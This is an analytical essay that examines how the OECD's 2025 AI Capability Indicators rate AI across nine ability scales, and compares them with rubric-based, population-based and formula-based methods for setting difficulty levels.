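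"All aspects" is the safer rule for readers who want to know what they can rely on, but a single remaining weakness can hide years of progress. Under "most aspects", progress shows up sooner, but readers learn less about what might go wrong. Publishing the level on each dimension next to the rating would avoid much of this problem. The OECD already describes the dimensions of its scales, and for social interaction it analysed several well-known systems on all seven dimensions.

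### The peer review of late 2024

The OECD held a structured peer review of its framework in late 2024, after five years of development. The OECD reports that 25 researchers from AI, psychology and education took part. Some reviewers judged whether the framework as a whole was comprehensive, and others assessed individual scales in their areas of expertise. The review went further than Elliott's design, which asked only for reviewers with the same expertise as the mapping team.

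Specialists and people who read all nine scales could find different kinds of fault. A vision specialist can notice that a team has misjudged a system for tracking pedestrians, but the Vision scale won't show them that two other scales are inconsistent about when AI will stop hallucinating. Someone who reads all nine can notice the inconsistency, but may not know enough about pedestrian tracking to question the Vision rating.

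The chapter on method reports the limitations of the beta scales as findings of the review. One is that language and vision have decades of benchmarks, while some other abilities have no formal tests. The OECD also plans to cover more capabilities, use benchmarks more consistently, clarify the human baselines, set up regular reviews, and address overlapping capabilities and multi-agent systems, in which several AI systems work together. Overlap affects how results are placed on the scales. Reasoning counts towards both language and problem solving, for example, so one weakness can lower several ratings, and readers may mistake it for separate problems.

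The OECD writes that the experts' feedback "guided refinements" to the beta version, but this doesn't show whether a reviewer's objection ever changed a rating. Most of the limitations are on a list of next steps, so they were still unresolved in the beta release. In its *AI Capability Indicators Technical Report*, the OECD (2025) aims to address initial feedback from computer scientists and policy makers. That report also contains a draft scale for consciousness, which the OECD left out of the beta release.

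Readers deciding how far to trust a rating would learn more from the reviewers' objections than from the number of reviewers. An official would treat the 3 for language with more caution if two domain-specific reviewers had argued for level 2, while the threshold would matter less if all of them had accepted the 3. Publishing the reviews with the teams' replies, as some scientific journals do, would give readers this information.

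### What can reviewers in the same field miss?

The OECD states that 32 experts wrote the chapters of the technical report and another 25 reviewed them. In its acknowledgements, the OECD thanks 33 people for "reviews or advice", and none of them is listed as an author. Some had worked with the project before, including Guillaume Avrin and Britta Rüschoff, who both contributed to its first volume in 2021. Such overlap is hard to avoid in a field with only a few hundred suitable experts, and people who know the project can also give more useful criticism. But they are less likely to question its basic approach than someone who has never worked on it.

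Each scale also had few reviewers. Even if all 25 had been domain-specific, the nine scales would have averaged fewer than three each. That may be enough to catch ordinary mistakes. If each reviewer independently has a 60% chance of noticing that a team used an outdated benchmark result, two reviewers will both miss it 16% of the time, and three will all miss it about 6% of the time.

These figures don't apply to mistakes that come from a shared assumption. The Language scale, for instance, treats hallucination as a weakness in language. A linguist might object that a person can speak perfect English and still be wrong about the capital of Australia, so false statements belong on the knowledge scale. If they were moved there, false statements would no longer be a reason to place language models on the threshold. Researchers who build and test language models are used to counting such errors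 against the models, so they may never raise the objection, and adding ten more reviewers from the same field would change little.

The OECD included psychologists and educators, who can challenge some of these assumptions. People who use the ability professionally could challenge others. For example, a court interpreter might point out that no benchmark in the mapping contains two people talking at once.

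Reviewers are also influenced by the draft rating they see. If the draft puts language at level 3, a reviewer needs a reason to reject that rating, and in a borderline case the arguments for either level are about equally good. For a stricter check, the OECD could give a second team the same descriptors and benchmark results but withhold the first team's rating. If the second team chose level 2, the OECD would know that the descriptors or the decision rule left too much to judgment. This would need more experts, but the OECD could limit it to ratings the first team considers borderline.

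Two teams with the same background could still make the same mistake. Someone has to run the systems on new tasks to find it, as Jia and Liang did with their altered SQuAD passages. If a mapping puts AI at level 3 for written comprehension, the best system should be able to summarise long reports it has never seen and keep their caveats. The team could commission 50 such reports, predict the result from its rating, and publish both the prediction and the result.

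## What did the OECD build, and how closely does it follow the design?

In June 2025, the OECD published its AI Capability Indicators, nine scales of five levels each. It developed them with a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts. Level 1 covers problems that AI has already solved, such as finding web pages with Google Search, and level 5 covers full human ability. The scales apply to every kind of AI, from programs that follow explicit rules to language models and robots, so a rating describes whichever kind does best.

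The OECD chose to rate abilities instead of work tasks. Economists who study AI and jobs often divide occupations into tasks, but a modern economy has thousands of tasks, and most require several abilities. For example, a nurse who persuades a frightened patient to swallow a tablet uses language, social skill and dexterity. A short list of abilities is easier to follow. The OECD also argues that human abilities change little, so the scales can stay the same while AI advances.

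These are the nine ratings, with the systems on which the OECD based them:

| Scale | Rating, November 2024 | Leading systems | What the next level requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Language models such as GPT-4o | Handling every form of communication and learning continuously |
| Social interaction | 2 | GPT-4o; Sony's robot dog AIBO | Reading body language and inferring what people intend |
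| Problem solving | 2 | Rule-based planners and similar programs | Turning everyday descriptions into structured problems |
| Creativity | 3 | AlphaZero, a game-playing program | Adapting work to its context as well as most people do |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Language models | Dealing with unfamiliar information and judging its own knowledge |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Language models and other generative AI | Learning step by step from experience |
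| Vision | 3 | Specialised vision systems | Coping with large changes in lighting and objects, and learning from feedback |
| Manipulation | 2 | Robotic arms in factories | Working in moderate clutter with varied objects |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Delivery robots and industrial automation | Completing multi-step tasks and working reliably with people |

These ratings describe the best AI as of November 2024. The OECD's *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities*, which sets out the project's work for 2026, still calls the indicators a beta version and lists updating them as one of two priorities for the year.

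A rating may also describe a different system from the one readers imagine. The OECD's example of a level 3 system for creativity is Google's AlphaZero, which found surprising strategies in games such as chess. The OECD rates language models at level 2, but someone who sees a 3 for creativity will probably think of a chatbot writing poems.

### Problem solving in full

Kenneth Forbus and Patrick Kyllonen built the Problem-solving scale on four dimensions: the type of solution required, the range of alternatives to consider, the amount of expert knowledge needed, and the difficulty of turning a situation into a form that a system can reason about. According to the OECD, the type of solution and the range of alternatives mattered most in the early decades of AI, while most of the remaining challenges concern expert knowledge and making sense of the situation. The hardest problems require common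 sense and social understanding even to identify the problem.

The scale mostly describes kinds of problem, so the hospital examples in this table are made up:

| Level | What the system can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Solve messy real-world problems that combine several fields, affect one another and involve complex social relations | Plan the closure of a hospital, including its medical, legal and social effects |
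| 4 | Notice problems in a complex social setting and work out how to approach them; learn from experience | Realise that two teams avoid each other at shift changes, and find a remedy |
| 3 | Turn an everyday description into a structured problem; reason about what people think and intend | Work out from a nurse's complaint why one room is always cold |
| 2 | Combine calculation with reasoning about space, time and change, when the problem comes in a field's standard terms | Predict from a technical description how the ventilation will behave if a fan fails |
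| 1 | Solve structured problems that come as equations, logical constraints or similar | Fill a nursing rota from a list of shifts and rules |

For each level, the OECD identified five to ten AI benchmarks as evidence, along with tests for people that researchers could adapt and, where they exist, examples of AI systems. Its main report doesn't name the benchmarks or give AI's results on them. The list extends to level 5, which is surprising because the OECD calls that level aspirational and Elliott expected such levels to have no benchmarks yet. The level 5 benchmarks may cover only parts of what the level describes, such as explaining professional knowledge clearly to a layperson.

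The rating of 2 depends on three kinds of symbolic program. A planner receives a list of possible actions, with the conditions and effects of each, and searches for a sequence that reaches a goal. A satisfiability solver looks for a way to meet every logical constraint in a set. A model checker searches the states that a chip or a program can reach for any that break a rule. The OECD places these programs at level 2 because they outperform humans in narrow areas.

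That reason is weak, because the level 1 descriptor already covers logical constraints, planning and scheduling. Filling a nursing rota is a level 1 problem even if a program does it in a second and a manager needs a day. The case for placing model checkers at level 2 is stronger, because that level includes following a system through many states and transitions. But level 2 also requires combining this with quantitative analysis, and the OECD doesn't say which of the programs combine the two.

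Language models can work from everyday language, but the OECD's experts considered them too brittle for level 3, including the preview version of o1, OpenAI's first "reasoning" model. However, the older GPT-3.5 had correctly answered three-quarters of the 16 PISA science questions in the OECD's 2023 test, and many such questions describe a situation in ordinary words, much like the word problems at level 3. That success rate may well be too low to count as reliable, but the main report gives no pass mark, so readers cannot tell how much better a model would have to be.

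### Manipulation in full

Elena Messina wrote the scale for manipulation, which means handling objects. She lists several things that make a task hard for a robot: the movements it involves, the properties of the object, the surroundings, and constraints such as a time limit or a narrow gap. A robot's level also depends on how much variation in these it can cope with. For this scale, the typical tasks in the table are the OECD's own:

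| Level | What the robot can do | Typical task |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Match a skilled person under strict time limits in any surroundings, and refuse tasks beyond its ability | Helping a person get dressed |
| 4 | Find partly hidden objects in heavy clutter and handle soft objects or moving parts, but less efficiently than a person | Unloading a dishwasher |
| 3 | Pick out an object in moderate clutter and handle shiny or low-friction surfaces within moderate time limits | Setting a table for a meal |
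| 2 | Handle various shapes and some soft materials, placed at random within an area; elastic and slippery materials remain difficult | Moving toy blocks from a table to a container |
| 1 | Move rigid, simple objects along preset paths in a tidy space, with wide margins of error | Putting cereal boxes into cases from positions it was taught |

Messina found 11 benchmark tasks that all covered some of the lower levels, but no benchmark that covered level 4 or 5 comprehensively. Elliott expected this. Even at the lower levels, few of the benchmarks have leaderboards that compare systems over time, so progress is hard to track.

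The OECD rates manipulation at 2 because robotic arms do well at specific tasks in controlled surroundings, such as factories, but have trouble with fragile or oddly shaped objects and with changing positions. It says a level 2 robot can still affect jobs wherever companies can standardise the objects and the workplace. A rating of 2 therefore matters much more to a factory owner, who can have every part delivered to a robot in the same tray, than to a care home manager, who cannot standardise residents' belongings.

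The reason for this rating is easier to check than the one for problem solving. An observer can tell whether a robot has laid a table in an ordinary dining room more easily than whether a program integrates qualitative reasoning with quantitative analysis.

### Are the typical tasks anchoring tasks?

Elliott's design defines levels by anchoring tasks, whereas the OECD published mainly prose descriptors, followed on most scales by examples or typical tasks. The OECD states that the levels are in order of difficulty, but the main report's chapters on the method and the scales don't mention experts ranking tasks, any measure of agreement such as Kendall's W, or any tasks dropped because experts disputed their difficulty. The OECD refers readers to its technical report for a fuller account of the method.

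In the same 2023 volume as Elliott's design, Mila Staneva sets out the requirement that non-experts be able to understand the measures. The prose descriptors in the 2025 scales meet this requirement well. Elliott's anchors were meant to fix the meaning of the words in such descriptors, but the 2025 scales do this unevenly.

The typical tasks for manipulation come closest to being anchors. Several are concrete enough to picture, and their order is plausible. The wording around them is less precise: level 2 covers "low to moderate" clutter and level 3 "moderately cluttered" surroundings, so a moderately cluttered desk could belong to either. In the 2022 study of occupational tasks, experts had trouble with scales that ran from low through moderate to high. The toy blocks and the table setting help because readers can compare the desk with them.

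Even so, someone would have to test the order of the two tasks. One roboticist might argue that laying out thin forks and fragile glasses is harder than unloading sturdy plates from a dishwasher rack that always has the same shape. Another might reply that wet plates are slippery and block each other from view. If ten roboticists ranked the two tasks, the OECD would know whether to keep them at different levels or describe them more fully.

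Some tasks appear at more than one level of the OECD's Vision scale. Face recognition in security systems is an example at level 2, and facial recognition is a typical task at level 3. Parts of autonomous driving appear at levels 2, 3 and 5, and inspection or quality control in manufacturing appears at levels 1, 2 and 4. Adjectives separate the levels. For example, inspection is "specialised" at level 2 and quality control is "intricate" at level 4. An expert therefore could not use "facial recognition" to decide between levels 2 and 3. A task with specific conditions would work better, such as recognising employees at a well-lit office door or finding one face in a crowd at night.

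The examples for metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking, are concrete, but their order is puzzling because most lay readers would rank the level 1 task as harder than the level 5 task. At level 1, a robot must tell its user how long it will take to cook vichyssoise, a cold soup normally made with cream, for guests who can't digest lactose. It has to decide whether it can replace the cream, get the ingredients and do all the cooking. At level 5, an assistant must find a computer file whose name refers to an eclipse or something similar, and email it to a man called Jason.

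José Hernández-Orallo and Kexin-Jiang Chen, who wrote this scale, could argue that their levels measure how much a task requires a system to monitor its own thinking, and that most of the difficulty of making the soup is in handling pans and knives. The assistant has to decide how similar a file name must be, whether it has failed to find the file, and whether it can use the email system at all. But the robot has to make similar judgements when it decides whether it can adapt the recipe. A panel that ranked the five examples first for overall difficulty and then for metacognition alone would probably have noticed the problem. Elliott's requirement that tasks make sense to laypeople as well as specialists would have excluded at least one of the two examples.

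A prose descriptor is harder to exploit than a single anchor. If the OECD defined level 4 of manipulation only as unloading a dishwasher, a company could build a machine for that one job and claim the level. A descriptor that also mentions hidden objects, soft materials and moving parts would make that claim harder to defend. Several anchors at each level would have the same effect, but ranking them would take more of the experts' time than most of the earlier studies did.

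### The rest of the design

The other parts of Elliott's design are easier to compare with the result:

| Design of 2023 | Indicators of 2025 | How closely they match |
|---|---|---|
| A large group from several disciplines develops the tasks | A core group of 30 developed the scales; teams of 1 to 14 authors wrote them up | Partly |
| Experts rank the anchoring tasks consistently | Prose descriptors, most with typical tasks; the main report gives no rankings | Not shown |
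| Upper levels go beyond current techniques, at least to expert performance | Levels 4 and 5 generally describe what AI cannot yet do reliably; the human standard varies | Mostly |
| Specialist teams map direct measures to levels and show partial success | Evidence differs between scales; each scale has one whole-number rating | Partly |
| Other specialists review the mapping | 25 researchers reviewed the framework and the scales | Closely |

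The size of the group matters most for the order of the levels. The nine scales have 32 named authors, but 14 of them wrote the scale for social interaction, while manipulation and knowledge had one author each. Messina may have consulted colleagues, and reviewers read the drafts. Still, independent rankings by a large group would be better evidence for the order of the tasks than even a good draft by one specialist. The scale for robotic intelligence is closer to Elliott's first step, since it was developed through a literature review, workshops and interviews to find a consensus among current researchers.

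Elliott also wanted the mapping to show where success is partial. The OECD does this in its commentary, for example when it places language models at the threshold of level 3 for language. But its table of ratings gives only whole numbers, so a system that has mastered half of level 3 receives the same 2 as one that has only just reached level 2.

The link between benchmarks and levels also varies. For metacognition, Hernández-Orallo and Chen took three sets of questions from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models. One set tests whether a model can identify the information it needs to answer a question, another whether it can judge if a fact is knowable, and the third whether it can reason about conflicting evidence. They estimated how much metacognition and critical thinking each question required, then compared the models' performance with those estimates. They also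 used general benchmarks to check whether the questions were sensitive to metacognition or merely hard.

This is the clearest link between test results and levels in the main report, because each question has its own estimated level. If a model answers most questions at level 2 but fails many at level 3, readers can see the evidence for a rating of 2. For problem solving and manipulation, the main report gives only the number of benchmarks and roughly which levels they cover. A reader can't trace how a robot's score on one of Messina's 11 tasks led to the rating of 2. The creativity rating had no comprehensive benchmark to draw on and relied on examples of AI systems, as did the social interaction rating.

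The OECD has begun to collect this kind of evidence more systematically. It says its *AI Assessments Repository* is meant to hold tests for all nine scales and five levels. Researchers can submit benchmarks, and the OECD and its expert group decide whether to use them in later updates. An entry that gave a benchmark's name, its level and the best score would let an outsider trace a rating to its evidence, but not confirm that the levels themselves are in the right order.

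The OECD also plans to survey experts regularly on statements about AI abilities that public benchmarks don't cover. The survey is modelled on a panel of economists run by the University of Chicago. The same experts could also rank a few typical tasks each month, which would supply the missing evidence at little extra cost.

### Why every rating is a 2 or a 3

Five of the nine ratings are 2 and four are 3. AI is unlikely to have advanced equally far in nine such different abilities, and the OECD attributes the similar ratings to the way it built the scales. For each ability, it described the main steps in development, then put the steps AI had already taken at the lower levels and those still to come at the upper ones.

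Level 1 covers what AI mastered long ago, so almost every active field will have passed it. Levels 4 and 5 generally describe what AI still cannot do reliably, so no field will have reached them. The best systems must therefore be rated 2 or 3, whether their field is close to human performance or far from it.

The manipulation scale shows how much a rating depends on where the authors drew the lines between levels. Suppose Messina had split level 2 into one level for objects in fixed positions in a factory and another for objects scattered on a table, then merged the top two levels to keep the total at five. The same robotic arms would then be rated 3, equal to vision.

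A rating of 3 means that AI has reached the third of five levels on that scale. Different authors chose the levels for vision and for language, so a 3 on both does not mean equal progress. Nor does a 3 show that AI is about halfway to human ability, because the remaining levels may be much harder to reach than the earlier ones. The OECD accepts that many researchers may disagree with how it distributed developments over the five levels.

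The clustering is less of a problem if the ratings serve as a starting point. A price index sets every item to 100 in the first year, so bread and rent start at the same figure even though they cost very different amounts. The figures become useful as they move apart. Likewise, if language later reached level 5 while manipulation stayed at 2, readers would learn that AI had reached the top of the language scale but had not moved up a level in manipulation.

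This requires the OECD to keep the descriptors fixed. If it rewrote them at each update so that recent achievements moved to the lower levels, every new set of ratings would again consist mostly of 2s and 3s, and the ratings could show no progress even after a decade of rapid advances.

### One level for seven dimensions

Most of the scales combine several dimensions in one level, and the scale for social interaction best shows how difficult that is. Brian Scassellati and his 13 co-authors use seven dimensions. Three describe the setting: whether the system has a body, whether it remembers earlier encounters, and whether it has an identity of its own. The other four are skills: communicating, dealing with emotions, perceiving social cues and solving social problems.

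The authors included the setting because level 5 stands for the full human ability, and people normally deal with one another in person, over months or years, as distinct individuals. They accept that people can interact briefly with something that has no body or identity, but a scale that ignored physical presence, duration and identity could give its top rating to a system that is charming for five minutes and then forgets the conversation.

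The OECD rates GPT-4o and AIBO at level 2 for almost opposite strengths: social memory in the chatbot, and a body, a basic identity and some social perception in the robot dog. The main report doesn't give a level for each dimension. The following made-up profiles fit its descriptions, with 0 for a dimension on which a system does not reach level 1:

| Dimension | Chatbot | Robot dog |
|---|---|---|
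| Body | 0 | 3 |
| Social memory | 4 | 2 |
| Identity | 0 | 2 |
| Communication | 3 | 1 |
| Emotions | 2 | 2 |
| Social perception | 1 | 2 |
| Social problem solving | 3 | 1 |

If a rating requires most aspects of a level, a system needs that level on at least four of the seven dimensions. The chatbot reaches level 2 on four and the robot dog on five, so both get a 2, although their levels match only on the emotions dimension.

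With seven dimensions, this rule gives the median, the middle value when the levels are in order. The median doesn't depend on how far the other values are from the middle, so the chatbot's rating would stay the same if its memory rose from 4 to 5 or its perception from 1 to 2. But if its handling of emotions improved from 2 to 3, it would be at level 3 or higher on four dimensions and its rating would rise to 3, although it would still have no body or identity. The robot dog has the same rating as the chatbot, but it would have to reach level 3 on three more dimensions to be rated 3.

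Buyers can't tell from the chatbot's rating of 2 how well it does on the particular dimensions they care about. The rating understates how useful the chatbot could be for a telephone helpline, where its lack of a body doesn't matter. A care home that wants a companion for residents with dementia may value something they can stroke, so the 2 overstates what the chatbot can offer there.

Anchoring tasks would not entirely remove the difficulty, because a single task usually draws on only some of the dimensions. One of the scale's level 3 examples is coordinating who goes first at a road intersection. A driverless car might learn to do this well without being able to hold a basic emotional exchange, which level 3 also includes. A test of that level would need several tasks that together cover all seven dimensions, and the OECD would still have to decide how many of those tasks a system must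 pass.

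## Can levels be set with rubrics and human data instead of expert rankings?

José Hernández-Orallo and Kexin Jiang Chen placed language models on the OECD's metacognition scale by estimating how much metacognition each test question required. With Patrick Kyllonen, who co-wrote the Problem-solving scale, they also took part in a study that applies this idea to 18 dimensions and more than 16,000 questions. In this method, a written rubric describes each level and a language model assigns each question a level, so nobody ranks the tasks. Other researchers have since tried to tie such levels to human performance or to set the distances between levels with a formula. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, instead orders tasks by how long skilled people take to complete them.

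### Rubrics for what a question demands

A demand level is a numerical rating of how much of one ability a task requires. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents 18 rubrics for assigning these levels. Eleven cover abilities such as verbal comprehension and logical reasoning, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two cover features that make a question harder without requiring more ability: "atypicality", which is how unlikely the question is to have appeared elsewhere, and "volume", which grows with the time a competent person needs to answer it.

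Each rubric runs from 0 (no demand) to 5+ (level 5 or above) and gives three example questions per level. These examples serve much the same purpose as anchoring tasks, but they come from the people who wrote the rubrics rather than from a panel's rankings.

The news report at level 2 of the comprehension scale can show how the scoring works. Suppose the report has 300 words and describes a flooded road and a warning from the council. The question is why most residents did not leave home that day. An annotator might score it as follows, though these levels are made up:

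| Dimension | Demand level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal comprehension | 2 | The reader has to connect the warning with behaviour described in other words |
| Attention and scan | 1 | The text is short, with few distracting details |
| Logical reasoning | 1 | One step leads from the warning to the residents' decision |
| Mind modelling and social cognition | 1 | The residents had an obvious motive |
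| Everyday knowledge | 1 | Most adults know that flooded roads are dangerous |
| Quantitative reasoning | 0 | The answer needs no numbers |
| Volume | 1 | A competent reader needs about two minutes |

The researchers also record a question's "unguessability", the chance of getting it wrong by guessing. It is close to 100% for an open question like this one and 75% for a question with four possible answers.

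A profile of this kind helps explain failures. If a system gets the flood question wrong, weak arithmetic can't be the cause. If it fails a question that needs level 2 comprehension and level 4 logic, and its logic is usually good only up to level 3, logic is the likely cause. A single benchmark score doesn't allow either inference.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, scored 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on all 18 rubrics, assigning 289,944 levels in total. A person who took 30 seconds per level would need about 2,400 hours.

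Zhou and colleagues had five people score a sample of the questions to check whether people understand the rubrics in the same way. They measured agreement with an index called r_WG, which equals 1 when everyone gives the same level and 0 when the ratings vary as much as random ones. The average over the 18 rubrics was 0.83. If a random rater picks each of the six levels equally often, this corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.7 levels. The raters could therefore tell easy questions from hard ones but would often have disagreed about whether a question belonged at level 3 or level 4.

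The five then used the Delphi method to settle on a joint level for each question, and GPT-4o's levels agreed with theirs at 0.86 on average. The paper reports this figure as r_WG in one passage and as a Spearman correlation in another. This matters because a Spearman correlation compares only the order of the questions. If GPT-4o had scored every question one level too high, the correlation would still have been perfect, but every ability the researchers derived from its levels would also have been one level too high.

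### How an ability is read from success rates

Most questions require several abilities, so a system may fail a comprehension question for reasons unrelated to comprehension. Zhou and colleagues reduce this problem by leaving some questions out. To calculate a system's success rate at level 3 of comprehension, for example, they exclude any question that requires more than level 3 of another ability. They then fit a logistic (S-shaped) curve to the success rates at each level and define the system's ability as the level at which the curve passes through 50%.

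A system's results for comprehension might look like this (the figures are made up):

| Demand level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 98% | 92% | 71% | 35% | 11% |

The curve through these points crosses 50% at 3.6, so the system's ability is 3.6. A reader used to the OECD's ratings could misunderstand this number, because the system gets more than a quarter of level 3 questions wrong. The same curve reaches 95% at about level 1.6, so the system would be rated 1 under a rule that requires 95% success. Both figures are correct, but a ministry that wants to rely on a system needs the 95% rating.

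Unlike a benchmark score, an ability doesn't depend on the mix of easy and hard questions. Llama-3.1-405B, a model from Meta, answered 62% of the selected questions on natural science correctly, and its ability was 4.3. Zhou and colleagues point out that if they repeated the level 5 questions 500 times, the model's average score would fall below 40%. Its success rate at each level would stay the same, so its ability would still be 4.3. The ability also doesn't depend on which other systems took the test, whereas estimates from item response theory change whenever researchers add new models.

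The method is weakest at the top of the scale. The researchers tested 15 language models, from an old one that answered 10% of all questions correctly to OpenAI's o1, which answered 84%. Few of the questions were at level 5, and the best models still answered many of those correctly. To make the curves fall, the researchers added an artificial point to each fit, with a success rate of zero at level 20, and gave it half the total weight. Some of the resulting abilities are above 5, and these depend partly on that point because no questions in the test set separated level 6 from level 7.

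### Do demand levels predict success on new tasks?

If the levels describe something real, they should help predict which new questions a system will answer correctly. Zhou and colleagues trained a statistical predictor for each of the 15 models. Each predictor estimated its model's chance of success from a question's 18 demand levels and its unguessability, without seeing the question itself. The researchers compared these predictors with two that used the question's text: one based on numerical representations of the words, and a language model fine-tuned for the task.

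They measured the results by AUROC. This is the probability that the predictor gives a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong, if someone picks one of each at random. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The averages give more weight to the stronger models:

| Questions to predict | Demand levels | Word representations | Fine-tuned language model |
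|---|---|---|---|
| From tasks seen in training | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| From new tasks | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 |

On familiar tasks, the demand levels did no better than the fine-tuned model, which had far more information. They did better on new tasks, and their advantage grew on new benchmarks, where the predictor based on word representations did slightly worse than guessing. The nineteen demand levels, which people can read, therefore carried over to unfamiliar material better than thousands of uninterpretable numbers. The OECD's scales have not had a comparable test, but one could check whether a system rated 3 for language succeeds on new tasks at level 3 and fails on those at level 4.

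An AUROC of 0.81 does not mean that 81% of the predictions were correct. For o1, the AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. The researchers attribute the weaker predictions for strong models mainly to the shortage of very hard questions.

GPT-4o was both the annotator and one of the models tested, and its successes were the easiest to predict. This is poor evidence that GPT-4o simply scored questions by how hard it found them, because on familiar tasks the other two predictors also did best on GPT-4o, and neither used its annotations.

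The study appeared as a preprint in March 2025 and in *Nature* in 2026, according to the AlphaGalileo news release *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*.

### Levels tied to the world's population

The rubrics were also meant to make a level 4 in one ability comparable to a level 4 in another. Zhou and colleagues began with the knowledge rubrics, whose levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate study and graduate study. They noticed that about one person in 10 could answer a level 2 question, one in 100 a level 3 question, and so on by factors of ten. They used this pattern as a rule of thumb for all the rubrics.

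The rule of thumb does not fit one of the researchers' own examples, the Sally–Anne story. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. The question is where Sally will look for it. The researchers suggest this may be a level 4 question for mind modelling, which by the rule only one person in 1,000 could answer. But psychologists use the story to test young children, and most get it right by about age five.

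*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* tries to replace the rule of thumb with data. If a share p of the world's population would answer a question correctly, its level is

L = −log_B(p)

The base B determines how much rarer success becomes with each level. When B is 10, a question that 10% of people can answer is at level 1 and one that 1% can answer is at level 2.

Nobody has given these questions to a random sample of the world's population, so the researchers asked language models to estimate p. They collected questions with known human results from five sources, including PISA and a similar school test, TIMSS. For each question, they told a model who had taken the test and what percentage had answered correctly. One PISA question gives a formula that relates the length of a man's steps to the number he takes per minute, and asks for his walking speed. Only 19% of the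 students got it right. The model has to estimate what percentage of all people would answer correctly, allowing for differences in schooling, what people forget after leaving school, illness and old age. If it answered 8%, the question would be at level 1.1.

The researchers tested this kind of reasoning on a smaller step whose answer they knew. They gave five language models the success rate of one group, such as the younger participants or those from one country, and asked for the rate of everyone who took the test. The table compares the models with the simplest alternative, which is to assume that everyone did as well as the group:

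| Test | Average error, five models | Correlation, five models | Average error, group's own rate | Correlation, group's own rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAR, a public set of reasoning questions | 3 to 4 points | 0.92 to 0.98 | 7 points | 0.95 |
| TIMSS, mathematics and science | 12 to 16 points | 0.53 to 0.71 | 13 points | 0.83 |

The models roughly halved the error on ICAR. On TIMSS, the best of them was barely more accurate than the simple assumption, and all five were worse at putting the questions in order of difficulty. The comparison is rough because the figures for the simple assumption are averages over groups. Still, it suggests the models added little or nothing on the test with the more varied participants. Their PISA results were in between, with errors of 9 to 11 points.

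The TIMSS figure is also an average, and the models did much better for some countries than others. In one cluster, which includes the United States, England and Australia, the correlation between the models' estimates and the real results was about 0.59. In another, which includes Singapore, Korea, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia, it was about 0.02, so the estimates gave almost no indication of which questions were harder. The researchers interpret this as an effect of cultural distance from the models' training text.

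Even a perfect result on these tests would not show that the models can extrapolate from the participants to the world population, which includes infants and people who never learnt to read. That is a much larger step than going from the younger participants to all participants. About three-quarters of the original ICAR sample lived in the United States, and most were students. The models also disagreed about how much success rates would change in the larger step. On the ICAR questions, DeepSeek v3.1's estimates for the world differed from the participants' actual success rates by 17 points on average, and Grok 3's by 34.

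Such disagreements can move a question by a whole level. Suppose 60% of a sample answer a comprehension question correctly, and one model adjusts this to 43% for the world population while another adjusts it to 26%. With the base of 1.6 that the study found for comprehension, the first estimate puts the question at level 1.8 and the second puts it at 2.9. If a model underestimates how well people in poorly represented countries read, it will place ordinary reading questions at too high a level, and AI systems that answer them will be ranked too high relative to humanity.

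The bases themselves are the study's most interesting result, because they are far from equal:

| Dimension | Estimated base | How many times rarer success is at level 5 than at level 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 32 | About 1,000,000 |
| Attention and scan | 17 | About 87,000 |
| Metacognition | 6.7 | About 2,000 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | About 670 |
| Comprehension | 1.6 | About 7 |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.3 | About 2.5 |

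Under the rule of thumb, every figure in the last column would be 10,000. Because the figures differ, reaching level 5 for comprehension is much less exceptional than reaching level 5 for knowledge. For mind modelling, people's estimated performance even improved at higher levels, when it should have declined. The researchers think they had too few hard mind-modelling questions, but the Sally–Anne example suggests that the rubric may also be part of the problem.

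These numbers are provisional. They combine GPT-style annotations with estimated success rates, and the tests contain far more easy questions than hard ones. For comprehension, the fitted line explains 43% of the variation among the level averages. The bases provide stronger evidence against the rule of thumb than for any particular replacement.

### Distances set by a formula

A third way to space the levels is to choose a formula. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, wrote their own rubrics, with levels from 0 to 5, for abilities that matter in ordinary jobs. They convert a demand level d into a difficulty δ:

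δ = e^(λd)

Here λ determines how steeply difficulty rises, and each additional level multiplies the difficulty by e^λ. The researchers set λ to 1, so each level is e, or about 2.72, times as difficult as the one below it. Level 2 has a difficulty of e², or about 7.4, and level 3 has a difficulty of e³, or about 20.1.

In their model, when a question requires only one ability, the odds of success fall by the same factor, about 2.72, at each level. If a system succeeds 80% of the time at level 2, its odds are 4 to 1. At level 3 its odds are 4 / 2.72, or about 1.47 to 1, which is a 60% success rate. At level 4 the rate is 35%.

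For questions that require several abilities, Prunty and colleagues had to decide how far strength in one makes up for weakness in another. The OECD faced the same problem when it chose between "most aspects" and "all aspects" of a level. For each ability, they calculate a margin, which is the logarithm of the system's ability minus the logarithm of the difficulty. If a question requires three abilities and a system's margins are 2, 2 and −1, the average of 1 would predict success, while the weakest margin of −1 would predict failure. The researchers use a formula in between that gives extra weight to the weakest margin. In this example the result is almost exactly 0, so the one weakness cancels the two strengths but doesn't outweigh them.

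The researchers used two language models to annotate about 19,500 benchmark questions for 18 abilities. The models hardly agreed at all on prospective memory (remembering to do something later) or on attention and inhibitory control, so the researchers dropped these two abilities, much as Elliott would drop a task that experts rank inconsistently. They merged the other 16 into eight broader dimensions because questions that required one ability often required others too. They then profiled six AI systems and asked 410 employees which abilities mattered most in their work. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was rated the most suitable system for all 18 work activities in the survey.

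These suitability scores compare systems with one another and don't estimate how likely a system is to do a job properly. The employees said how important an ability was, not how much of it the work demanded. For example, language may be very important to a receptionist who needs only a moderate level of it.

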